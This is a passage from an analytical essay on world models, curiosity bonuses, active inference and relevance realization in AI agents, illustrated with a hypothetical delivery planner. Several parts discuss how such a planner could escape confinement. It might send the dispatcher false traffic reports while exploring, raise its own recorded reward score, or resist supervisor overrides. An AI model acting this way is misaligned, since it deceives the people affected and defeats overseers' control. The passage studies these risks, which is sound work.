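$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an outcome with a probability of 0.5, the largest possible errors are:

| Failure rate | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
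| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | no useful limit | 0.22 | 0.07 |

Depth can make up for poor performance. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success at depth 101 has to encode the probability as accurately as a perfect agent at depth 11. But even a perfect agent at depth 101 may not have to encode rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, the formula allows an error of about 0.0045, so the agent's choices may be consistent with the outcome never happening.

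By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the next step can always make the best choice without revealing anything about the size of any probability. For example, it can choose the turn most likely to lead to a clear street without knowing how likely that turn is to work. Such an agent might still have a detailed model, but the proof shows that its success doesn't require one. A delivery firm can't make much use of this result, because a delivery route has many steps.

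### Chance and hidden states

Cifuentes's 2026 extension, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops two of the assumptions. The agent may choose at random, as long as its failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always has at least half the best chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing about Elm Street. The extension can also recover the model from a narrower set of goals, each offering a choice between two sequences, whereas the original bets combine a huge number of sequences.

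The extension also covers agents that can't see which state they are in, even in worlds where every state looks the same. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. An agent can wander at random until it happens to take Elm Street the required number of times, without ever knowing that it has. It needs knowledge only for its first decision, when it has to pick the likelier bet.

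The theorem fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes. In a world where everything looks the same, an agent could meet every such goal as well as possible without knowing anything about the true probabilities. Penalising slow agents might also make the theorem fail. Both limits matter in practice. A delivery firm, for example, would score its planner on recorded arrival times, which are observations, and would want the parcels to arrive today.

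### Competence in some places

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to the assumption that an agent does well on every goal. They prove that, for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its goal and the present state will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. A guarantee that covers all goals of every depth therefore cannot apply to such an agent.

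One proposed test examines a single transition (the step from one state to another after a particular action) at a time. If the agent passes a series of bets about a transition, its choices must encode the probability of that transition accurately. For small failure rates, the largest possible error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the original formula. In one comparison at depth 100, the maximum error was 0.67% under the new formula and 5.31% under the original. The tester must know the true probability or have a good estimate of it, so the test is better suited to auditing an agent in a simulator than in an unfamiliar city.

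Lu and colleagues also tested an agent in a maze with 625 positions. They placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but it often went round in circles when it had to fetch the pen and write on the paper. A general agent's model can therefore be much more accurate in some parts than in others. A delivery planner, for example, might predict traffic very well but the dispatcher's actions only roughly.

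In an earlier experiment, Richens and colleagues found that their method can still work for agents that fail at some goals. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The average error in the recovered model still fell at about the rate the formula suggests, as long as the agents did well on average.

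### Whether it is a world model

Zhu points out that researchers use "world model" for many things, including learned simulators and video generators, and that on some views even a policy implicitly contains one. Richens and colleagues use the term for a table of probabilities for what each action leads to. They acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that the agent plans with such a table. The conference version was titled *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), and the current title replaces "need" with "contain". But an agent could need the information without using it as a model.

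Their claim is still much stronger than the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, in which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that a controller would count as a model under that theorem even if it took the same action in every state. Their own theorem requires the agent's choices to contain enough information to predict what will happen.

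The recovered table includes the effects of the agent's own actions, but it may not show which of two simultaneous facts causes the other. Suppose the dispatcher's good mood and a spare van always appear together. An agent could successfully pursue every goal in that environment without knowing whether the mood makes the van available or the van improves the mood. If the depot changed so that one could appear without the other, the agent would need to know which was the cause. Richens and colleagues combine the theorem with earlier research by two of them and conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

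### From varied goals to a wide scope

The theorem takes the environment as given, so it does not imply that any very capable AI must model the whole world, people included. If the environment's states describe only streets, parcels and one van, an agent that succeeds at every goal there needs to model only those things. If the states also describe the dispatcher, the goals include getting the dispatcher to send help twice and then to refuse it. An agent has to encode the dispatcher's responses only if it is competent at goals like these, and a planner trained to put delivery stops in order may never have pursued one.

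A single goal requires much less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much an observer with no prior knowledge learns from one optimal policy for one reward. In an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions, the answer is exactly $n \log m$ bits for a very broad class of rewards. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is

$$20 \times \log_2 5 \approx 46 \text{ bits,}$$

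slightly less than it takes to store six letters of ordinary text. The same environment has 2,000 probabilities, and recording even one of them exactly could take an unlimited number of bits.

These figures give the minimum an agent must encode, so they can't show that a narrow planner knows nothing else. Richens and colleagues note that their method may underestimate how much an agent knows if it plans badly. A planner might also learn about the dispatcher because the dispatcher appeared in its training data, or because an exploration bonus rewarded it for trying unfamiliar things. A firm therefore can't show that its planner knows nothing about people by pointing out that the job doesn't require it to.

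A system trained only on harmless tasks may still have broad knowledge. The goals in the proof involve little more than making repeated trips and betting on the results, yet an agent that did well on enough of them would encode what it needed, in principle, to pursue any goal in that environment. Richens and colleagues suggest this may be how large AI systems acquire abilities that nobody trained them for.

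Value equivalence is more informative about the task model, because it concerns a model the planner uses. A planner with a single fixed reward can safely ignore the light, however capable it becomes. But the dispatcher affects the reward, and the process that calculates the reward might too, if it is part of the environment. A model trained to support the best decisions must account for such factors wherever they change which decision is best.

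## Curiosity and precision weighting

A planner that learns from its own results learns mainly about the options it already uses. Suppose the delivery planner always sends the van down Elm Street, which gets it to the northern stops on time nine days in ten. The planner has never tried Mill Lane, and as far as it can tell, the lane is equally likely to be fast enough to get the van there on time every day or too slow to ever do so. Each morning the planner compares a 90% chance with a 50% chance and picks Elm Street. If Mill Lane is fast, the planner will never find out, because driving down Elm Street gives it no evidence about the other route.

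The value of information would correct this if the planner applied it to the whole series of deliveries. Trying the lane once lowers that day's chance of arriving on time by 0.4. There is an even chance that the lane is fast, which would raise the chance by 0.1 on every later day. With $n$ days left after the trial, the planner should try the lane if

$$0.5 \times 0.1 \times n > 0.4,$$

which means if more than eight days remain. But the planner can do this sum only if it has a probability for Mill Lane and knows roughly how long it will keep making deliveries. An exploration drive is a cruder substitute that rewards the planner for trying unfamiliar things, whether or not they have any known use. Researchers call this kind of reward intrinsic motivation.

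### Rewarding surprise

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total reward at each step as

$$r_t = r_t^{e} + \beta\, r_t^{i}$$

where $r^e$ is the reward for the task, $r^i$ is the bonus for exploring, and $\beta$ sets how much the bonus counts. The bonus matters most when task rewards are rare. In a maze that pays out only at the exit, an agent moving at random gets no guidance until it happens to reach the exit.

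In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed using prediction error as the bonus. The agent's world model predicts the next observation, and the worse the prediction, the larger the bonus. As the agent revisits a place, its predictions improve and the bonus shrinks, so it does better by going somewhere new. The bonus can work well on its own. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), an agent got through more than 11 levels of a Mario game without any reward from the game.

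An agent that earns a bonus for observing what it can't predict can keep earning it by watching the leaves of a tree, because nobody can predict exactly how they will move. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak et al., 2017) therefore distinguishes things the agent controls, things it doesn't control but that affect it (such as a vehicle with another driver), and things like the leaves, which it doesn't control and which don't affect it. The aim is for curiosity to respond only to the first two. The distinction between those two nearly matches the one between an effect model, which should cover what the agent controls, and a task model, which should also cover the other vehicle. The paper's method trains a network to work out, from two successive observations, which action the agent took in between. The leaves don't help with that, so training doesn't push the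 network to represent them.

### The noisy television

The method fails if the agent can change the channel on a television. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that the network then has to represent the picture, because it depends on the agent's actions, even though the next picture is unpredictable. The *Large-Scale Study* tested this by putting a television in a maze and giving agents an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, though with enough time some agents still came to collect the maze's reward consistently. According to the study, the same problem occurs without randomness if the model is too simple, or observes too little, to predict ordinary events.

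*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains the failure in terms of decision theory. The prediction-error bonus is a rough estimate of the value of information, and the estimate is badly wrong for the television, since watching it is worth nothing.

Schmidhuber's own remedy was to reward the fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. Suppose the agent's error on the television is 1.0 both before and after an update to its model, while its error on an unfamiliar street falls from 0.8 to 0.4. A bonus for error still favours the television. A bonus for learning progress, measured as the difference between the logarithms of the old and new errors, gives

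$$\ln 1.0 - \ln 1.0 = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \ln 0.8 - \ln 0.4 \approx 0.69,$$

so the street wins. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. Hou and colleagues do it with a second network, which estimates the error that the previous version of the model would have made. They relate this bonus to information gain, which measures how far new data shift an agent's beliefs about how its environment works. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, they prove that the bonus is zero exactly when the data have taught the agent nothing.

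One of their experiments uses MountainCar, a standard test in which a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. They removed the usual rewards, placed three reward points at random, and divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 bins. Each method's score is the share of bins its agent visited, averaged over five runs. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its observations with random numbers.

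| What earns the bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error on features the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |

The third row shows the method of Pathak and colleagues, which collapsed when the agent could produce noise itself. Learning progress held up much better, but its lead over disagreement among models is small given that there were five runs and they varied a lot. It also explored less than several other methods when there was no noise, so there seems to be a tradeoff between robustness to noise and exploration without it.

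None of these bonuses depends on whether something is relevant to the agent's job. Like the television, a dispatcher who answered requests at random would soon stop producing a bonus for a planner rewarded for learning progress. A dispatcher with regular habits would keep producing one until the planner could predict those habits.

### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Since 2025, researchers have added similar bonuses to the reinforcement learning that teaches language models to reason. One reason, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), is that usually only the final answer earns a reward, like the exit of a maze. Another is that a model's answers may become more alike during training, which is why *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) adds a curiosity reward.

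The methods differ in what they treat as new. *CDE* (2025) uses how low a probability the model assigns its own answer, *Count Counts* (2025) favours reasoning steps the model has rarely reached before, and *ExTra* (2026) measures how much answers differ in meaning.

Gibberish plays the part of the television here, because it is always improbable. *CDE* limits the damage by capping the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward:

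$$\tilde{r} = r + \min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\right)$$

$B$ is the model's surprise at its own answer, $\alpha$ scales it, and $\kappa$ sets the cap. If a correct answer earns 1 and $\kappa$ is 5, an unusual correct answer can earn at most 1.2. A wrong answer that earns 0 gets no bonus, however unusual it is. *Count Counts* filters the bonus instead. For example, it gives no bonus for Python code when the model has to solve a maths problem without tools. Its designers have therefore judged in advance that code is irrelevant to such problems.

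These bonuses change which attempts training reinforces. They encourage a model to reason about the same question in more varied ways, but this gives it no new facts about the world. The effect could differ in an agent with a search tool or an email account, because an unusual attempt might include looking something up or writing to someone.

### Expected free energy

Active inference makes curiosity part of the objective instead of adding it as a bonus. It grew out of predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce its errors. An agent can reduce an error by changing its beliefs or by changing the world to fit the prediction, so goals can be represented as predictions. A delivery planner built this way would give "the van is on time" a high probability and then act to make it true.

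To choose an action $u$, the agent looks for the lowest expected free energy. With the notation of *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* slightly simplified, this is

$$G(u) = \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln P(o)\big]}_{\text{goal-seeking}}\ \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln Q(x \mid o, u) - \ln Q(x \mid u)\big]}_{\text{information-seeking}}$$

Here $o$ is what the agent will observe, $P(o)$ is how strongly it prefers to observe $o$, $x$ is the hidden state of the world, and $Q$ represents the agent's beliefs. An action scores well if the agent expects to see what it prefers and to learn a lot about the hidden state from what it sees.

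Suppose the planner gives "on time" a preference of 0.8 and "late" a preference of 0.2. Elm Street's goal-seeking term is $-(0.9 \ln 0.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.36$. Driving down Mill Lane for the first time settles a question with two equally likely answers, for an information gain of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

| Option | Goal-seeking term | Information-seeking term | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
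| Elm Street | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Mill Lane, untried | 0.92 | −0.69 | 0.22 |
| Mill Lane, known to be fast | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Mill Lane, known to be slow | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |

The planner tries Mill Lane on the first day, then keeps using it if it is fast and goes back to Elm Street if it is slow. This result depends on how strong the preferences it was given are. If they are 0.99 and 0.01 instead, Elm Street scores 0.47 and the untried lane 1.61, so the planner never leaves Elm Street. *Resilience and active inference* describes the same pattern more generally, with uncertainty about the environment favouring exploration and very definite preferences favouring going straight for the goal.

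### Turning attention up and down

Predictive processing also includes a theory of attention. Some prediction errors are more trustworthy than others. *Metacognitive Feelings* contrasts a clear road by day with a foggy road at night, where a surprising sight is more likely to be noise. According to the theory, the brain multiplies each error by its precision, which is the inverse of the variance it expects in that signal. *Cultural Affordances* compares this to turning the volume of an error up or down.

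Suppose the planner predicts that a street will take 20 minutes. A traffic camera indicates 40 minutes, an error of +20, and a driver radios that it will take 15, an error of −5. The planner corrects its prediction by a share of each error, equal to that signal's precision divided by the total precision. The prediction and the driver's message each have a precision of 1.

| Weather | Camera's precision | Camera's share | Driver's share | New estimate (minutes) |
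|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 35.5 |
| Fog | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 22 |

Each signal reports the same thing in both rows. Fog lowers the weight on the camera, which raises the relative weight on the driver's report even though the driver is no more reliable. If the planner used the fog weights on a clear day, it would send the van into a traffic jam that the camera had plainly shown.

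A reliable signal can still be useless. For example, a good camera at the depot gives very precise information about the pigeons on the roof, which the planner doesn't need. *Memory formation as selection* explicitly distinguishes precision (estimated reliability) from salience (significance to the system).

### Does this solve the frame problem?

According to Reynolds's *Framing the predictive mind* (2024), Linson and colleagues claimed in a 2018 paper that active inference "dissolves" the frame problem, because an organism's prior expectations already settle what is relevant to it. Andersen, Miller and Vervaeke argued in 2022 that predictive processing and relevance realization support each other. Relevance realization is Vervaeke's name for the continuing process by which an agent comes to treat some things as relevant. As Reynolds presents their view, relevance amounts to precision weighting,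 and trade-offs such as those between exploring and exploiting, or between focusing and spreading attention, limit what an organism can find relevant.

Julian Kiverstein, Michael Kirchhoff and Tom Froese claim less in *The Problem of Meaning* (2022). They argue that organisms escape the problem because they have needs. Food matters to a bacterium because it would die without it, so the bacterium doesn't have to search everything it knows to work out that food is relevant. The mathematics of free energy can't provide such needs, since it applies equally well to swinging pendulums. The three offer it as a tool for modelling agents that have needs, and say the models they have in mind have yet to be built.

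Reynolds objects that identifying relevance with high precision begs the question, because it doesn't explain how a system gives high precision to the right things. The trade-offs are too general to explain this, since an agent that has somehow settled on exploring must still choose which of many things to explore. He worries that precision weighting becomes "akin to a magic modulator".

His other main objection is that Bayesian reasoning can only weigh hypotheses that a system already has. In one of Reynolds's examples, Sherlock Holmes notices a ventilation shaft and thinks of a snake. Holmes can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely the snake is once he has thought of it, but something else has to bring it to mind. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) also finds the theory's accounts of relevance "explanatorily inadequate", and adds that every other framework in cognitive science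 has failed too.

The objection about precisions is only partly convincing. A system can learn from its own past errors how much to trust a camera in fog, and *Predictive Coding* (2021) suggests that evolution may have fixed some precisions in advance. But even *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025), which works within the theory, says the principles for assigning precision are underspecified.

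The objection about candidates is harder to answer. Like the value of information, the information-seeking term covers only hidden states for which the model already has a variable. Plain prediction error has a small advantage here, because an error that keeps recurring can be a sign that the model is missing something. If the northern stops keep finishing early on Fridays, the planner will keep registering the error, but it would still need some way to think of the dispatcher.

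### Learning for its own sake

On the last day of deliveries, a planner that follows the value of information stays on Elm Street, because it would have no later chance to use what it learned about Mill Lane. A planner that minimises expected free energy one step at a time still prefers the lane, by 0.22 to 0.36. *Regimes of Expectations* defends this attitude, arguing that resolving uncertainty is valuable in itself, regardless of its expected usefulness. Minimising expected free energy can also produce searches that serve a goal. *Action perception as hypothesis testing* describes agents in a maze that look for a cue to the reward's location, then collect the reward.

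A planner that seeks information only to serve its goal stops when nothing more could change its plan, so it never studies the pigeons. If it is also rewarded for learning itself, it stops only when it runs out of things it can learn. It might work out how the dispatcher's mood depends on football long before that mattered to a route. Both kinds of search widen the planner's background knowledge.

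Neither curiosity nor precision weighting widens the effect model by itself. A planner can know when the second van usually comes without knowing what a message to the dispatcher would change. The curiosity method of Pathak and colleagues comes closest to teaching the planner what a message would change, because it favours whatever the agent's own actions can change. But even a planner that knows a message can bring the van earlier has no reason to send one until an earlier van would improve its score.

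Exploring can break confinement before that happens. If a planner sent the dispatcher a few false traffic reports just to see what happened, it would already be steering the dispatcher, even though it had no plan for using the result. The firm could avoid this by letting the planner learn only from records, but then the planner would learn about Mill Lane only if some other driver had used it.

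## Whether a computer can judge relevance

The delivery planner can consider driving down Mill Lane because its model already contains the lane. Most of the methods so far likewise rank factors that a planner already represents, and don't explain how it comes to consider new ones. Some cognitive scientists believe that no program can do this, because only living things can judge relevance. If they are right, a computer can plan only within a frame that somebody else supplied.

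### A theory of the process

Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012), in *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, argued that the problem of explaining relevance realization runs through all of cognitive science. They wanted a theory of how agents come to treat things as relevant. Vervaeke thinks a theory of which things are relevant is impossible, and a listener's notes on one of his lectures, *Ep. 30*, outline why. A science needs categories whose members are alike, as triangles are, so that what it learns from some members holds for the rest. A football result, a low bridge and a dispatcher's mood have nothing in common except that each may matter to a delivery on a particular day, so studying many relevant facts would tell us little about the next one.

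*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl, Vervaeke and colleagues, 2024) compares relevance with fitness in evolution. No trait makes an animal fit in every environment, yet biologists have a good theory of natural selection, the process that fits animals to their environments. A theory of relevance realization would likewise describe a process whose results depend on the circumstances.

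The process they have in mind is opponent processing, in which an agent keeps adjusting the balance between opposed strategies. The most general opposition is between efficiency and resilience. The notes on another lecture, *Ep. 31*, illustrate it with machines. Using the same few functions for everything is efficient. A special-purpose tool sits idle most of the time, but it can cope when the general-purpose one fails. Similarly, a delivery planner that assumes one average speed for every street is efficient. A planner that also has a separate rule for market days leaves that rule unused for most of the week, but needs it to get the van past the market. According to *Rationality and Relevance Realization*, the agent has to keep adjusting the balance because nobody can work out the best one in advance.

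None of this rules out a computer judging relevance. Jaeger and colleagues themselves say that the 2012 account stays within a computational framework. They object that it takes the agent's goals for granted, and they replace it with a much stronger claim.

### Small and large worlds

Their argument uses a distinction from the decision theorist Leonard Savage. In a small world, the possible states and the available actions are settled beforehand, as they are in chess. In a large world, they aren't. Clear signals are rare, new kinds of situation keep turning up, and hardly any problem arrives with a definition. In outline, the argument runs:

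1. An algorithm works only in a small world, because it operates on symbols and rules that somebody supplied.
2. Organisms live in a large world. Before they can reason about a problem they have to define it, which means picking out what is relevant.
3. No set of rules can fully capture this picking out.
4. Organisms do it anyway, from bacteria to people.
5. So relevance realization is not an algorithm, and no algorithm can do it.

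The argument depends mostly on the third step, and Jaeger and colleagues give several reasons for it. Nobody can list in advance the features that might matter, and there may be infinitely many, since a situation can be divided up in endless ways. The relevant features share no property that a rule could search for. Jaeger and colleagues also use Fodor's point that choosing a quick search method already takes a judgment of relevance, which starts a regress.

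A programmer could supply several frames and rules for switching between them, but together these would just be one larger frame. Jaeger and colleagues compare their conclusion to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, according to which every sufficiently complicated formal system has some truths it cannot prove.

Jaeger and colleagues argue, as Kiverstein and his co-authors did, that organisms escape the frame problem because they have something at stake. They trace this to the way a living cell continually rebuilds itself. Its enzymes drive the reactions that replace the enzymes, and if the cycle stops, the cell dies. Staying alive is therefore a goal that nobody assigned to the cell, and its surroundings are good or bad for it by that standard. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poison. Relevance also depends on the organism's body. Water is as thick as syrup to a paramecium, which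 has to drill through it, whereas a porpoise barely feels the thickness and needs a streamlined shape instead.

A program has no such stake. Reinforcement learning uses "rewards", but Jaeger and colleagues regard the word as a metaphor because a designer decides what to reward.

### If the argument is right

A planner that can't decide for itself what is relevant to a problem can't consider anything outside the frame it was given. This seems to make it easier to confine. A logical planner with no term for the dispatcher, for example, already can't make plans that refer to the dispatcher.

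It helps much less with a planner built on a language model. Jaeger and colleagues accept that a frame can be indirect and implicit, as when a system learns from data without labels. A frame learned from a large share of everything people have written already includes dispatchers, the end of long shifts and false traffic reports, so the planner could use them without reframing anything.

Jaeger and colleagues also accept that a program can superficially imitate relevance realization. The dispatcher would respond to a false report in the same way whether the planner had realized the report's relevance or only imitated doing so, so their argument could be correct about minds and still not protect the delivery firm from such a report.

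### Where the argument is weak

The claim that algorithms are confined to small worlds is clearly true of their symbols, but less clearly true of what those symbols describe. The Unix softbot used a fixed set of commands to find files that nobody had listed. A language model has a fixed vocabulary, but that vocabulary can form endless new sentences, some about situations nobody foresaw.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a related mistake, which they call the redescription fallacy. It is to reason that because a model learned by predicting the next token, predicting tokens is all it does. It would be a similar mistake to reason that a system built from fixed symbols can handle only a fixed list of problems. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that the space of all possible sentences is itself a frame. That may be true, but it is hard to think of anything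 a delivery firm would need to consider that no sentence could describe.

Their example of the bacterium is also a problem for their argument. They say that it has very little flexibility and that its responses are habits evolution built through trial and error, yet they hold that it realizes relevance no less than a deliberating person does. That would mean an organism can realize relevance within a frame that its history supplied, and training is also a history of trial and error. If evolution can give a bacterium its frame, it isn't obvious why training on broad data couldn't give one to a model.

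The comparison with Gödel supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. An incompleteness result would mean that no algorithm captures relevance realization in its entirety. It would not mean that algorithms do it badly, or that they "never even encounter" the problem. If Chow is right, people also miss some of what is relevant. Chow's reply to Fodor suggests that the regress stops wherever a habit replaces a choice, and both evolution and training can produce habits.

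I think having nothing at stake explains why a program wouldn't give itself a job, but not why it would fail to recognize what is relevant to a job it has. The dispatcher affects whether parcels arrive on time, whether or not the planner wants them to. Millière and Buckner report that the philosopher Patrick Butlin distinguishes being an agent from having desires. In his view, a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs that help achieve a goal over several steps. Having desires takes more, including an integrated set of goals that the system acquired through learning. Most agents built on language models get their goals from designers and so lack desires in this sense, but many arguably meet the standard for agency. Such an agent could learn that the dispatcher is useful for a goal it doesn't care about.

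Jaeger and colleagues also argue against the view that brains are computers. The theory of computation began as a description of people working through calculations by rote, and they say that anyone who finds computation in the brain is confusing a description with the thing it describes. Philosophers still disagree about this. Michael Kirchhoff brings a similar charge against computational models in general. In *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, Frances Egan denies that her account contains any such confusion, and Kirchhoff repeats the charge in *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*. The dispute matters for what brains are, but it can't settle what a planner can do, since everyone agrees that the planner runs on a computer.

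### Ten facts about a city

Part of the question can be tested with language models. Their central mechanism, attention, is a limited relevance judgment. For each token, the model combines information from the other tokens, weighted by how much each one matters in that context. In "the van couldn't pass under the bridge because it was too low", this weighting can help a model connect "it" with the bridge and not the van. The model learns in training how to calculate the weights, so no programmer sets them for each sentence. But attention selects only from the text the model is processing.

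Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, turned the philosophers' frame problem into a written task. The model plays a city guide and receives ten facts, including that a car has broken down in the street, children are playing in a square, an apartment building could collapse at any moment, the trains are running late, a shopping mall is giving away ice cream, and mimosa is flowering in a park. A visitor wants to go to the library. The model has to say which facts affect the choice of route and which it can ignore, then suggest a route.

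In the second half of the task, the path near the café has closed, there is construction on the way, and the visitor now wants to take a train to a museum after the library. The late trains, which had no bearing on the walk to the library, are now relevant. This is sensible to test, because Dennett's sandwich-maker would also change plans on hearing that the turkey was poisoned.

Oka gave the task five times to each of 13 models, one of which was a compressed version of another. The prompt contained no worked examples (a zero-shot test). An answer could earn up to 10 points on each of six criteria, for a maximum of 60. Several commercial models consistently scored high. The open models' scores varied with size, compression and whether the models had been trained to follow instructions.

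There are good reasons not to read much into this:

- There was only one frame-problem scenario, so a high score might reflect skill with city directions.
- Only one criterion, worth 10 of the 60 points, was specifically about selecting relevant information. Another was about how clearly the model explained itself.
- The prompt gives no map. Nobody can tell whether the unsafe building is anywhere near the route, so there is no correct route to compare an answer with.
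- The open models were tiny, with fewer than four billion parameters, and Oka capped the length of their answers but not those of the commercial models.

The commercial models were GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Stronger systems have since overtaken all four. The result suggests what was already possible in early 2025, but it doesn't measure how much better the newer systems are.

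The larger limitation is that the computer only has to decide which of the ten facts in the prompt to ignore. Someone had already chosen those ten from everything that could be said about the city.

### Keeping track of crates

*ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) tests language models on something closer to the logicians' frame problem. In a typical question, the model is given a description of depots, trucks, hoists and crates, is told that a truck drives from one depot to another, and must judge whether a long list of statements about the crates is now true. The truck in this example is empty, so the crates stay as they were, and the model has to carry the old facts forward to answer correctly.

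According to Wu and Liu, the models' errors on such tasks are closely related to the frame, ramification and qualification problems. In a depot, the corresponding errors would be losing track of a crate that nobody touched, forgetting that a truck's crates travel with it, and letting a hoist that is already in use lift another crate.

To fix this, they make the model work through the actions in order. It first extracts the starting state, the actions and the question. Then, for each action, it checks that the action is possible and writes out the new state of every object. It answers the question only after the last action. The prompts describe in ordinary English what each action requires and changes.

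GPT-4o answered between 89% and 97% of a set of block-stacking questions correctly without this method, depending on the type of question, and 100% with it. Results on the depot questions were more mixed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Effects of actions, asked directly | Effects, step by step | State of the depot, asked directly | State, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
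| GPT-4o | 79.1 | 90.7 | 73.7 | 94.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 81.4 | 86.1 | 76.3 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.1 | 44.2 | 81.6 | 65.8 |

The method helped the two larger models and hurt the small one, perhaps because a mistake in one step carries over into all the later ones. As with Oka's test, these models are older, so the direct scores probably understate what current models can do.

Still, much of the old frame problem has gone. Wu and Liu describe what actions require and change, and the larger models fill in most of what stays the same without a list of frame axioms.

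However, they do so in a small world, where the text lists every object and describes every action. The remedy also depends on the world being small. Like Dennett's second robot, a model that writes out the state of each object after each action ignores nothing, which is possible for a few crates but hopeless for a city.

### Familiar answers

Even on described problems, a good score can mislead. Millière and Buckner distinguish performance (how well a system does on a test) from competence (the underlying ability). Models that solve advanced mathematics problems have failed variations on the old trick question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Models' scores have also collapsed after other small changes that would hardly trouble a person. Researchers often take such failures as evidence that models are too sensitive to irrelevant features of a task and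 rely on patterns memorised in training.

In the trick question, as in Luchins's water jars, a well-practised answer may get in the way of a simple one. Work from 2025 by Kim and colleagues, cited by Millière and Buckner, gives some evidence of how this could happen inside a language model. They found that language models can form a general mechanism for judging syllogisms that ignores their irrelevant subject matter. Conflicting knowledge about the world, stored elsewhere in the model, can override this mechanism.

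People have the same weakness. They are more willing to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, and Lampinen and colleagues found the same bias in language models in 2024. If errors like these showed that a system has no ability to ignore what is irrelevant, they would show the same about people. Most of the collapses that Millière and Buckner cite come from studies published in 2023 and 2024, so they are better evidence of how language models can fail than of how often the strongest ones fail now.

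### When nobody has written the list

In a described problem, a planner judges relevance by sorting facts that somebody has already put into words, but in an open situation it also has to think of the facts. Oka's task could test this if the prompt left out the late trains and the visitor just asked to go on to the museum by train. A good guide would ask whether the trains were running, and might also check that the library was open, which the original prompt does not include.

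A language model may judge relevance well for ordinary things. People have written a lot about cancelled trains and closed libraries, so the model has many chances to learn in training that they spoil plans. It has much less evidence when the connection is local. Its training text is unlikely to link a particular dispatcher's generosity to a particular football team. To find that link, the planner would have to search the firm's records and have some reason to compare the two.

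Tools reduce the difference between the two tasks. When a planner looks up the train times, the delay is then stated in its prompt, like the problems that the better models in Oka's test handled well. The planner still has to decide what to look up, but it can pick a source worth checking without first identifying the relevant fact, and a wrong guess may waste only one search.

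## The argument that a planner's scope widens whenever widening pays

A planner with a search tool can find out about things beyond its task, but it has to treat them as worth looking into. According to one argument it will, as long as they would improve its results. The argument has five premises:

1. A competent planner has to judge what is relevant, because it can't model everything.
2. Training shapes these judgments by how much they improve outcomes.
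3. Some things outside the planner's assigned domain would improve its outcomes.
4. The judgments generalise to those things, so the planner comes to treat them as relevant.
5. The cost of a wider model, a preference for simple models and the designer's constraints all fail to prevent this.

If all five are true, confinement fails wherever breaking it would help the planner do better.

### What training rewards

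Planners clearly need to judge what is relevant, because modeling everything makes sense only in very small worlds, such as a simple maze.

The premise about training fits some planners much better than others. A programmer chooses the vocabulary of a STRIPS planner, and the planner's successes and failures don't change it. An imitation learner learns to predict what a person would do next, so training corrects it when it differs from people, whatever the results. If the delivery firm trained a planner to copy its drivers, the planner would contact the dispatcher about as often as drivers do, even if doing so more often would save time.

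Reinforcement learning fits the premise best because it strengthens whatever led to a higher reward, but the exact training objective matters. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* concerns agents whose chosen actions may change before they take effect, as when a supervisor overrides a route. Some standard agents ignore this possibility because of how training defines their objective, so they have no reason to prevent the overrides, even if doing so would get them more reward.

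Whether anything outside the domain would help depends on the job. Knowing about the street outside doesn't help a chess program win, but the dispatcher can make a delivery route faster. A system trained on reward, however, can nearly always gain from something outside its domain, at least in principle, because the process that calculates its reward is also part of the world. Even a translation system scored only on its text would gain from anything that raised the recorded score. The harder questions are whether the planner will treat such things as relevant and whether anything will stop it from doing so.

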